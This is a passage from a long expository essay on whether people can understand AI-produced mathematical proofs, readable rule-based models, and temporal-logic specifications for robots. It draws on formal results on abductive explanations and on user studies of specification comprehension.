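Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that some human proofs are also too big for one person, such as the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which took decades and fills thousands of pages. He argues that it may likewise "take a village" of mathematicians to understand what an AI system produces. The comparison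 is fair about size, but each part of the human classification had at least one author who understood it when they wrote it, and other mathematicians could ask that author about it. With the Riemann proof, mathematicians have to start from the code. Buzzard said of the theorem, as McBurnett quotes him, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

A readable proof can still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. So for a while, the only proof mathematicians could rely on was one they could not read.

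Specialists have understood some AI results very quickly, though. The best example concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which was that any map made of polynomials has an inverse made of polynomials if its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. This determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a Jacobian determinant of 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (u, v) to (u − v², v).

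On July 20, 2026, Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI model Claude Fable. Checking such a counterexample requires computing the map's Jacobian determinant and showing that the map has no inverse, for instance by finding two points that it sends to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it the same day in the proof assistant Isabelle, as described in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). A day later, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new, Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

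Even this short result is only partly explained. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show that a few simple properties account for which products of variables appear in the map, but they could not explain the coefficients.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. OpenAI published ten more results in August 2026, each with a Lean certificate and a walkthrough of the model's reasoning, according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Some AI researchers argue that such proofs are easy for specialists because they combine familiar ideas and leave little new to learn.

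The two Anthropic proofs suggest that familiarity matters more than length for understanding a proof. They are of similar size, at 13.4 and 17 million lines. Buzzard could soon say what the Fermat proof does because it follows a 1995 exposition that number theorists know well and, by his account, adds nothing mathematically. The Riemann proof has no such exposition. Torres reports that Tao, on a first look, could tell that it draws on arithmetic geometry and much of the Langlands program, which concerns deep connections between number theory and other fields, but recognising these areas is far from following the argument.

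Tao rated three results announced on November 20 by how "digested" they were. A proof about Euler's equations for fluids was readable, a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations was readable but incomplete, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao urged mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on digestion, until each result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Much of that work is finding good definitions and intermediate results, as p2 to p10 were for parity. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to hold up even before the Lean community had checked it, but he thinks distilling its ideas will take years.

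## Working out what a set of readable rules implies

Good definitions can make a set of formulas shorter, but even a short set can be hard to think through. Suppose a building has ten smoke detectors, and the alarm sounds if any of them detects smoke:

```
alarm = x1 or x2 or ... or x10
```

A decision tree for this alarm checks the detectors one at a time. If x1 detects smoke, the answer is "alarm"; if not, the tree checks x2, and so on. When only the tenth detector detects smoke, the path through the tree is "not x1, not x2, ..., not x9, x10". All ten conditions are readable, but the first nine are not part of the reason for the alarm, because smoke at the tenth detector is enough whatever the others detect.

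### Abductive explanations

Researchers call the set {x10} an abductive explanation of the alarm. Let κ be the function that a model computes, v an input, and c = κ(v) the model's output. A set S of features (the separate facts that make up an input) is sufficient if

for every input x, if x agrees with v on every feature in S, then κ(x) = c.

A sufficient set S is an abductive explanation if removing any one member would make it insufficient. One output can have several abductive explanations. If detectors 3 and 7 both detect smoke, {x3} and {x7} are each an abductive explanation.

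A contrastive explanation is a set of features, with no unnecessary members, that could change the output if they took other values. With smoke at detectors 3 and 7, the only contrastive explanation is {x3, x7}, since both must clear before the alarm stops. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, so a program that has found all of one kind can work out the other kind from them.

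### Redundancy in decision trees

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that every decision tree for the alarm has this problem. Whichever detector the tree tests first, a "yes" determines the output and a "no" leaves the same task with one detector fewer. With n detectors, some path must therefore contain n conditions when one of them is enough to explain the output. Since n can be any number, a path can be longer than the explanation by any factor.

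Few functions have a tree with no redundant conditions. In such a tree, the paths to each answer must form an "or" of "and" terms in which every condition is necessary and no two terms ever apply at once. Even Tom's smile has no such tree. If a tree asks whether Mia is Tom's daughter, and then whether he sees her, it has the path "daughter, not seen, no smile", although not seeing her is enough to rule out a smile. Reversing the questions only moves the redundancy to another path. The hall light with ten switches has a tree without redundancy, because its state always depends on every switch, but that tree has 1,024 paths.

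Redundancy is also common in practice. Izza and colleagues list 24 trees from textbooks and papers, all with at least one redundant path. They also trained trees on public datasets with two programs. On average, 32% of the paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI, which is designed to produce readable trees, and 47% in trees from an older program, ITI. The share varied widely between datasets. In Interpretable AI's trees, it was 86% for a dataset about cars and zero for handwritten digits.

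One published tree predicts whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe from five of the nine squares. An algorithm that searches for the best small tree produced it, yet six of its eight paths are redundant. Three paths lead to "not won":

```
N1   no X in centre, top left or bottom right
N2   X in bottom right; no X in centre, top left, bottom left or top right
N3   X in top left; no X in centre, bottom left or top right
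```

Suppose X holds the two right-hand corners and none of the other three squares. The tree predicts a win by a path with five conditions, but the two corners are enough to guarantee that prediction, because the X in the bottom right rules out N1 and the X in the top right rules out N2 and N3.

A program can find such explanations in the same way. It drops one condition at a time and checks whether the input could now follow a path to a different answer. If so, it puts the condition back. This takes polynomial time, growing at most with the number of features times the size of the tree. Interpretable AI took an average of 70 seconds to learn a tree, and removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds.

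The reduction can be large. In a tree for a thyroid dataset, one path has 40 tests, some of which repeat a feature, but conditions on five or six features are enough.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability is defined narrowly as having short explanations. A redundant path still accurately records the tests the tree applied, and its conditions guarantee the output. But it misleads when someone uses it to judge which conditions mattered. Another of the published trees predicts reoffending from earlier offences, age and juvenile crimes. For a 20-year-old with two earlier offences and no juvenile crimes, the path includes all three, but the juvenile record makes no difference to the prediction, so a lawyer who read the path could waste effort on that record.

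### Why decision lists are harder

A decision list is a series of rules joined by "else", like the four-line list that Rudin prefers to COMPAS. That list predicts no arrest for a 30-year-old woman with one earlier offence. The prediction comes from the last line, `else → no arrest`, which has no conditions, so a reader has to work out the reason from the lines above it. There are two abductive explanations. Her age and number of offences are enough, because a 30-year-old man with one offence would get the same prediction. Her sex and number of offences are also enough, because a woman of any age with one offence would get it too.

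When a rule does have conditions, they may not be the reason for the output. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives this list:

```
R1   if x1 and x3               → 1
R2   else if x2 and x4 and x6   → 0
R3   else if not x1 and x3      → 1
R4   else if x4 and x6          → 0
R5   else if not x1 and not x3  → 1
R6   else if x6                 → 0
     else                       → 1
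```

Suppose x2, x4 and x6 are true and the rest are false. Then R2 applies and the output is 0. But R2's conditions do not guarantee this output, since R1 would apply first if x1 and x3 were also true. One abductive explanation is that x3 is false and x4 and x6 are true. When x3 is false, neither R1 nor R3 can apply, so either R2 or R4 gives 0. Compared with R2's conditions, this explanation leaves out x2 and adds x3.

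A patient reader can work all this out for a list this short, but long lists are harder. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) cites a 2023 proof by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev that finding even one abductive explanation for such a list is NP-hard. Suppose every rule in a list answers "yes" and the final "else" answers "no". To show that some fact guarantees a "yes", one must show that no combination of the other facts reaches the "else". Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A tree avoids this difficulty because each path to "no" states all its own conditions, so a program can check the paths one by one.

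### Rules that conflict and conditions that do nothing

Siala and colleagues study rule sets, in which the rules have no order. Removing the order makes each rule easier to read on its own, but two rules may now apply to the same case and give different answers. Their example has four rules:

```
R1   salary > 0, size ≠ 140, age > 10, colour = blue, weight > 80   → 1
R2   salary > 0, size = 140                                        → 1
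R3   salary > 0, weight > 90                                       → 1
R4   size > 120, weight < 85                                       → 0
```

They add the background knowledge that people have a salary exactly when they are 18 or over. Each rule is easy to read, but the set has three faults that are harder to see:

- R1 and R4 conflict. Both apply to a blue case with a salary, size 130 and weight 82. R2 and R4 conflict too, for instance at size 140 and weight 70. R3 and R4 never do, because no weight is both above 90 and below 85.
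- The condition `age > 10` in R1 does nothing, because anyone with a salary is at least 18.
- The condition `size ≠ 140` in R1 also does nothing. If the size is 140 and there is a salary, R2 gives the same answer anyway.

A reader could find the useless age condition from R1 and the background knowledge, but would have to compare R1 with R2 to find the useless size condition. When rules conflict, a reader also needs to know how the program breaks ties, which is not in the rules.

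Siala and colleagues prove when a person can simply read the explanation off the rule. If a rule tests features for exact values and conflicts with no other rule, its conditions are sufficient. If there are also no conflicts or useless conditions anywhere in the set, they form an abductive explanation. (This second result needs the default answer, which applies when no rule does, to differ from the rule's own answer. Otherwise a condition can be unnecessary because the default would give the same output without it.)

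Common toolkits rarely meet these requirements. The data-mining program Orange produced rule sets averaging 175 rules, and about half of all pairs of rules with different answers conflicted. For Boomer, 99% of such pairs conflicted, but Boomer is designed to combine many overlapping rules into one accurate prediction, so its result is weak evidence about rule sets in general.

Decision trees cannot have conflicts, since each case follows one path, but many had unnecessary conditions. The analysis finished within an hour for 175 classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. All 175 had conditions that other paths made unnecessary, and on average these were a third of all conditions. Removing one may make another necessary, so an engineer could not always delete the whole third. Only 135 of the 177 classification trees from Interpretable AI had such conditions,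 which made up about a tenth of all conditions in those trees.

Rules that describe another model can conflict as well. The Anchors method explains a black-box model's prediction with a rule that is supposed to be sufficient for that prediction. Siala and colleagues generated such rules for a neural network that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, 3,212 (3.6%) conflicted. When two conflicting rules apply to the same person, at least one must be wrong about what the network predicts.

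### What it costs to question different models

Judging which of two models looks more readable is subjective, so *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares classes of models by how hard it is to compute the answer to an exact question about them. The class for which the answer is easier to compute counts as more interpretable for that question. The paper compares decision trees, single weighted sums with a threshold, and neural networks with several layers, all with yes-or-no inputs.

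| Question about one input | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Are these features sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | co-NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If only some features are fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

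A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is probably harder than an NP-complete one and would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions and are widely believed to be harder still.

On the usual assumptions about these classes, the question in every row is easier to answer for a tree than for a neural network. This is the best mathematical support for the common belief that trees are more interpretable. But the third question, finding the smallest sufficient set, is easier for a weighted sum than for a tree, even though a weighted sum consists entirely of numbers. Suppose an application needs at least 6 points to succeed, and its four features are worth 5, 3, 2 and 1. If an applicant has all four, a program can find the smallest sufficient set by adding the largest values first, which gives 5 and 3. For a tree, a program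 can quickly find a sufficient set with no unnecessary members, but finding the smallest one may require comparing a huge number of combinations. Counting is harder for weighted sums than for trees, although it is easy when the weights are small whole numbers, and a program can always approximate the count efficiently.

Barceló and colleagues also show why questions about neural networks are so hard to answer. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − a) acts as "not a", and one that computes max(0, a + b − 1) acts as "a and b". A program can quickly combine such units into a network equivalent to any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Any question that is hard to answer about these formulas is therefore also hard to answer about neural networks.

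The advantage of trees therefore comes from their restricted structure rather than from being symbolic. Checking whether some features are sufficient is as hard for unrestricted formulas of this kind as it is for a network, because it requires working out what a knowledge base implies. In full first-order logic that problem is undecidable, whereas a program could check a network with a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs by trying every combination, however long that took.

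The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) also lists both symbolic and numerical models among those that are easy to explain and those that are hard. Finding one abductive explanation takes polynomial time for decision trees and for naive Bayes classifiers, which combine probabilities. It is intractable for decision lists and for random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. It is also easy for monotone classifiers, in which raising an input can never lower the output. To check whether some features are sufficient, one can set all the others to their lowest values, then to their highest, and see whether the output is the same. This check takes only two runs of the model and doesn't require reading it.

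Later papers extend these comparisons. *Hard to Explain* (2024) covers explanations for realistic inputs only, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covers combinations of models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers models that add up separate contributions.

These results concern worst cases, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition captures what people mean by interpretability. The definition depends on the choice of questions and does not account for how long a person would take to answer them.

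### Leaving the work to software

One defence of readable rules is that a program can do this work. The rules have exact meanings, so a program can find useless conditions, list every conflict and produce explanations that are certain to be sufficient. Marques-Silva points out that NP-hard problems are often manageable in practice, because programs that solve satisfiability problems have improved greatly. These programs can explain decision lists and random forests efficiently, even though the worst cases are hard.

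A trained neural network also has an exact mathematical definition, so the same questions make sense for it, but they are harder to answer for larger networks. Marques-Silva reports that explaining medium-sized and large networks has been a challenge since 2019. Newer methods handle bigger networks by guaranteeing the output only for inputs close to the original, which is a weaker guarantee than an abductive explanation provides.

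This defence is good, but it changes the original claim. A formal model is now useful mainly because tools can analyse it, and people read what the tools produce. They must then trust the tools or have a way to check them. Marques-Silva describes early work on certified explanations, but that work covered only monotone classifiers.

An abductive explanation can also have too many conditions to read. A program can then offer a shorter set that makes the answer very likely instead of certain. One answer can also have many short explanations. In a tree that Izza and colleagues trained on a dataset called coil2000, one path with ten conditions has 39 different explanations, each using two to four features. A person who sees only one of them may wrongly conclude that the other features could not have produced the same answer.

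## Whether people can check a system by reading its formulas

A smoke alarm's rule depends only on the state of its detectors. Rules for a robot also have to cover the order and timing of events. Engineers often write these rules in temporal logic, which adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "in the next step", and `a U b` means that a holds until b does. In linear temporal logic (LTL), these operators describe an endless sequence of steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measurements and time limits, so `G[0,20]` means "at every moment from 0 to 20".

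Suppose a robot has to reach a flag within 30 steps and must never come within one square of a guard. An engineer writes this specification, which every plan the robot makes must satisfy:

```
F[0,30](at_flag) and G[0,20](distance_to_guard > 1)
```

In English, the formula requires the robot to be at the flag at some point in the first 30 steps and to stay more than one square from the guard for the first 20. Most plans that come to mind satisfy the formula and succeed. But the robot could also satisfy it by waiting until step 21, passing within one square of the guard and reaching the flag at step 28. Changing 20 to 30 fixes the specification.

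Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system satisfies its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification captures what people want. Software can do much of the verification, but validation needs a person who knows what the system is for, so readable formulas ought to help most with validation.

### Judging plans for capture the flag

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this on 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods, the field that specifies and checks systems mathematically. Thirteen counted as familiar with the field. All 62 participants learned the notation and the rules of a simple game of capture the flag, and practised with feedback.

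Each participant then judged 30 cases. A case consisted of a map and an STL specification for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. There were three possible answers:

- every plan that satisfies the specification wins;
- no plan can satisfy the specification;
- some plans that satisfy the specification lose.

Some specifications appeared as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees.

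Participants got 45% of the cases right on average (standard deviation 20 percentage points). Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, meaning that every plan they permitted won, so a person who approved everything without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to approve specifications. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly and misjudged those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Anyone who did this in the robot and guard example would approve the faulty formula. This habit is dangerous in safety work, where checks are meant to find plans that fail.

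Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28). However, the thirteen who were familiar with them were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. The English text had no logical symbols, so unfamiliar notation can't fully explain the low scores. Complexity had no significant effect either, but errors rose slightly with length, and the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, so the result doesn't show that people would do equally well with long ones. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

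Siu and colleagues also searched one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable". They found 25 claiming that people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited relevant social science research but did not use it in their methods. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors. One search can miss papers, but a result of zero out of 25 is unlikely to be due to chance.

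### Making people draw the plans

If people approve a specification after imagining one good plan, making them work through several might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 adults and a simpler game, in which a blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each person judged ten specifications, each 43 to 97 symbols long, as either valid or invalid.

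Two groups had to draw paths on the map before answering. They needed three winning paths that satisfied the specification to call it valid, or one losing path that satisfied it to call it invalid. In one of these groups, a program rejected any path that broke the specification, while the other group got no feedback. A third group answered without drawing paths.

| Group | Correct | Average time |
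|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%. All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. Each group had fewer than 20 people and a single session, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one despite the extra time.

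Guessing between two answers is easier than guessing among three, so the rise from 45% to 65% does not mean that people had become better at the task. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had given up, which probably raised the average. The bias towards approval did not clearly recur, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The evidence for low accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence for this bias.

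The drawings show that some people gave the correct answer for the wrong reason. Without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. When a specification allowed blue to lose, people who correctly rejected it were more likely than those who wrongly approved it to have drawn a path that broke it. The losing path they had found was often one the specification didn't permit.

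One participant used a better method and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. If the robot couldn't get caught even then, the participant only had to check whether it would reach the target in time.

### Mistakes about individual formulas

To judge a specification, people must first understand what each formula means. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people understand LTL formulas in *Little Tricky Logic*. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed. Greenman and colleagues asked students on a logic course, and researchers who had used LTL before, to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

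| Participants | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Many of the reading mistakes came from ordinary English. "The music plays until the guests leave" could be true in English even if the guests never leave, but `music U leave` is false unless they eventually do. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 missed this requirement. People also read "always" into formulas that lacked it. The formula `Red -> X(X(X(Red)))` means that if a red light is on at the start, it is on again three steps later. Several researchers took it to apply whenever the light was on, which would need the "always" operator, G, in front.

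Writing formulas was harder. One task was to state that a red light is on in exactly one step. A researcher wrote an answer equivalent to the first line below, and the second line is correct:

```
F(Red and X(G(not Red)))
(not Red) U (Red and X(G(not Red)))
```

The first formula requires the light to be on at some moment and to stay off for good afterwards. It allows earlier flashes, so a light that goes on, off, on and then off forever satisfies it. The second formula also requires the light to be off until that moment. Four of the researchers' answers contained this kind of mistake.

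Researchers had found similar problems years earlier with Z, a specification language based on sets and logic. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, ran four experiments with 120 people who knew Z and had some training in logical deduction. One experiment tested what people inferred from "if" statements. A rule for a nuclear reactor, simplified here, was:

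```
coolertemp > Maxtemp  ->  not (status = Ok)
```

If the status is not Ok, we can't conclude anything about the temperature, because something else may have gone wrong. In the hardest versions of this task, up to 45% of participants drew a conclusion anyway. Across the experiment, they were right 79% of the time with abstract rules about colours and shapes and 90% with realistic rules like this one. Familiar names seem to have helped, but in the other three experiments people often did better with abstract material.

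Different people also tended to make the same mistakes. In a pilot study, every participant mistranslated one simple piece of Z into English in the same way. Vinter and colleagues warn that team members may miss such errors when they review each other's work, because a second reader is likely to misread the formula too.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, are more optimistic. They tested 25 students who had spent about two months on a Z course. The students answered 89% of questions about mathematical symbols correctly and 79% of those about "if" statements, but only 66% when one "if" contained another. They did worst, at 63%, on operations that left something unstated. They seem to have read the specifications as programs. In most programming languages, a variable that an instruction does not mention keeps its value, but in Z it may take any value.

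Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer conclude that modest training is enough to understand specifications, and that the earlier findings do not necessarily hold. But their 79% score for "if" statements matches Vinter and colleagues' figure for abstract rules. The tasks were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but the two teams disagree more about whether such a score is good than about how well people do. It may be good enough for a student learning Z, but someone checking a specification has to get many such steps right in a row. At 79% each, five independent steps would all be right only about 31% of the time.

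### How far the results apply to engineers

One objection to the capture-the-flag studies is that most participants were beginners. In the first study, 49 of the 62 were unfamiliar with formal methods, and such people would not be asked to approve the specification for a real robot. Experience seems to help. Expertise was the best predictor of correct answers in Vinter and colleagues' experiment on "if" statements, and the researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study made fewer mistakes than the students.

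The thirteen experienced participants in the first capture-the-flag study did only slightly better than the rest. Siu and colleagues point out that formal methods courses teach people to write rules rather than to find ways around them, so auditors or lawyers might do better. Thirteen people are too few to settle how well experts can do. The evidence on beginners is much clearer, and it counts against the idea that owners of household robots could check new behaviour by reading formulas.

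The task was also hard because participants had to consider every plan that a specification allowed. In a separate set of questions, Greenman and colleagues asked people whether one given sequence of steps satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found higher accuracy, although people still had more trouble when the sequence did not satisfy the formula. The comparison is rough because the participants and the number of possible answers also differed. Still, it makes sense that one sequence is easier to judge than all of them, since working out everything a set of formulas implies can be hard even for a program. The harder task is the relevant one for safety, which depends on all the sequences.

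A better objection is that engineers do this work with model checkers rather than by eye. These programs can prove whether a system can ever break a given formula. A model checker could have settled every case in these games, because the rules for winning are simple enough to write down. Hurley and colleagues chose simple rules so that each question would have a definite answer, but the rules stood in for aims that are much harder to formalise, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists".

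Before a model checker can test whether a system meets an aim like that, an engineer must write the aim as a formula, and somebody must check that the formula is right. Greenman and colleagues note that if the system and the formula contain the same mistake, the tool will not detect it. Hurley and colleagues quote the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who attributes almost all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than to faults in carrying them out. Model checkers therefore greatly reduce how much people have to read, but people must still read the formulas, where mistakes matter most.

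### Translators, tutors and examples

People can now use language models to write the formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. These rates are higher than the students' in Greenman and colleagues' study, although the tasks were different. With five attempts, the models produced at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but somebody then has to recognise which one is correct.

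Some of the wrong formulas looked right. One requirement was that an operator may override an automatic mode except under two special conditions, called EMCON and HERO. With its symbols spelled out, GPT 5-mini's formula was:

```
G((automatic and not EMCON and not HERO) -> X(override_permitted))
```

This requires the system to permit an override when neither condition applies, but it does not forbid one when either applies. Only 17% of all attempts at this requirement were correct. A reader could easily miss the fault by reasoning that if normal conditions allow an override, special conditions must not. Vinter and colleagues found that people handled this type of inference worst on average, with 73% correct. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes could be just as hard to see.

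Newcomb and Ochoa asked each model to explain its formula in English, and they recommend checking the explanation against a timeline that a separate program draws from the formula. The timeline is the safer check because a model that misinterprets "except" may explain the intended meaning instead of the formula's actual meaning. The experiment measured the quality of the formulas, but not how well non-experts could judge them using the explanations and timelines.

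Translation by fixed rules avoids that risk, but the result can be hard to read. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) describe a program that turns `F(n -> G(z))` into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which they admit is confusing. The program is part of an online tutor that builds its wrong answers from known misconceptions, so it can tell learners which misconception they may have. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. The most common mistake was still misjudging where "always" applies. These figures show that the misconceptions persist, but they don't measure how much the tutor reduces them.

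*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, a system that translates a robot's English instructions into LTL and builds a plan to satisfy the resulting formula. According to the paper, the plan is guaranteed to be correct only relative to the translation, the objects that the system has matched with the words, and its model of the robot's actions. Somebody still has to inspect the translation and the matched objects to find out whether the robot will do what the user meant.

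Another kind of aid shows people examples of behaviour that fits a formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates dangerous driving situations from a safety standard into STL with the help of such a tool, called STL Debugger. The user writes a formula, looks at the examples, and revises the formula if one is not what they meant. The researchers found the tool useful even though they had backgrounds in logic. This is encouraging, but they were reporting on their own work, not running a controlled test.

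The examples must include the ones that reveal the mistake. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating a varied set of behaviours that only just satisfy the specification. STL makes this possible because a program can calculate how close a behaviour comes to breaking a formula. If the robot must stay more than one square from the guard, a plan that keeps two squares away has a smaller margin than one that keeps five away.

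Searching for plans with small margins would find many borderline cases, but the margin depends only on what the formula mentions. In the faulty specification for the robot, the guard no longer affects the margin after step 20, so a plan that passes close to him at step 25 can have as large a margin as a safe one. Anyone who saw that plan on a map would reject it, but the search might never find it.

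## Whether readable rules help people predict and learn

Checking a specification means thinking about every behaviour it allows. Many people who read rules have an easier task, which is to predict what the rules imply in one new case or to learn from them how to do something. In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed three criteria for judging learning programs, which *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying only the data.

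A program that learns logical rules automatically meets the strong criterion, but testing whether it meets the ultra-strong criterion requires an experiment on people. Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt at such an experiment.

### Family relations and invented chemicals

They based their measure on the comprehension tests that schoolchildren take. The comprehensibility of a program is the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying the program briefly and without seeing it again. (In practice, their first experiment displayed the program again with the first question, so it tested memory less than the definition suggests.)

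That experiment used four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The program always called the relation `p`, and the students had to work out what it did. One version of `ancestor`, in arrow notation, was:

```
q1(x, y)              → p1(x, y)
q2(x, y)              → p1(x, y)
p1(x, y)              → p(x, y)
p1(x, z) and p(z, y)  → p(x, y)
```

Here `q1` is "father", `q2` is "mother" and `p1` is "parent". The 78 participants were cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course. Some saw the words `father` and `mother` instead of `q1` and `q2`. Some programs left out `p1` and listed every combination of mother and father separately. For each relation, the students answered seven questions about who was related to whom and suggested a meaningful name for `p`.

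| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score out of 7 | Average score of those who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who found the right name answered more questions correctly, but Muggleton and colleagues point out that working through the questions may have helped them find the name, rather than the other way around. Students who were told to think of a name first did no better on the questions than the others. In a pilot study, however, some students wrote names next to the predicates before answering, though nobody had asked them to, so they seem to have found names useful.

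Muggleton and colleagues conclude that familiar words such as `father` made the programs easier to understand than anonymous symbols did, although they do not report the scores for this comparison. The evidence that `p1` helped is weak. `p1` should have helped most with great-grandparent, where it replaces eight rules with three. Scores on that relation were higher with `p1` only when the other predicates were anonymous and students answered the questions before suggesting a name, and that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Many students already scored close to 7, which left little room for improvement.

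The second experiment addressed Michie's ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about invented chemicals so that nobody would recognise it. They gave 22 students examples and asked them to work out the rule. Thirteen wrote an answer, and only one was right. The other 21 students then averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases. After they had seen four rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples, their average rose to 5.24. A separate group of 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different.

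This is good evidence that people can apply a rule they could not have found, at least when the rule is short and they know the notation. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because part of it may have come from students with a rule being more willing to answer. Students without a rule probably often answered "don't know". If five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, as in the first experiment, guessing on those would have earned them about 2.5 points.

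### When explanations make people worse

A rule can also harm performance. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation as a difference:

effect = accuracy after studying the explained examples − accuracy after studying the examples alone

The explanation is beneficial if this number is positive and harmful if it is negative. The first experiments tested explanations of noughts and crosses on British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the children seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information.

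Ai and colleagues disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which two players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Every winning set corresponds to a line in noughts and crosses, but the layout hides this.

A program learned how to win from positions where a win was one, two or three moves away. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In ordinary English, they are roughly:

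- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair and, once your opponent has blocked it, leaves a position that you can win in two.

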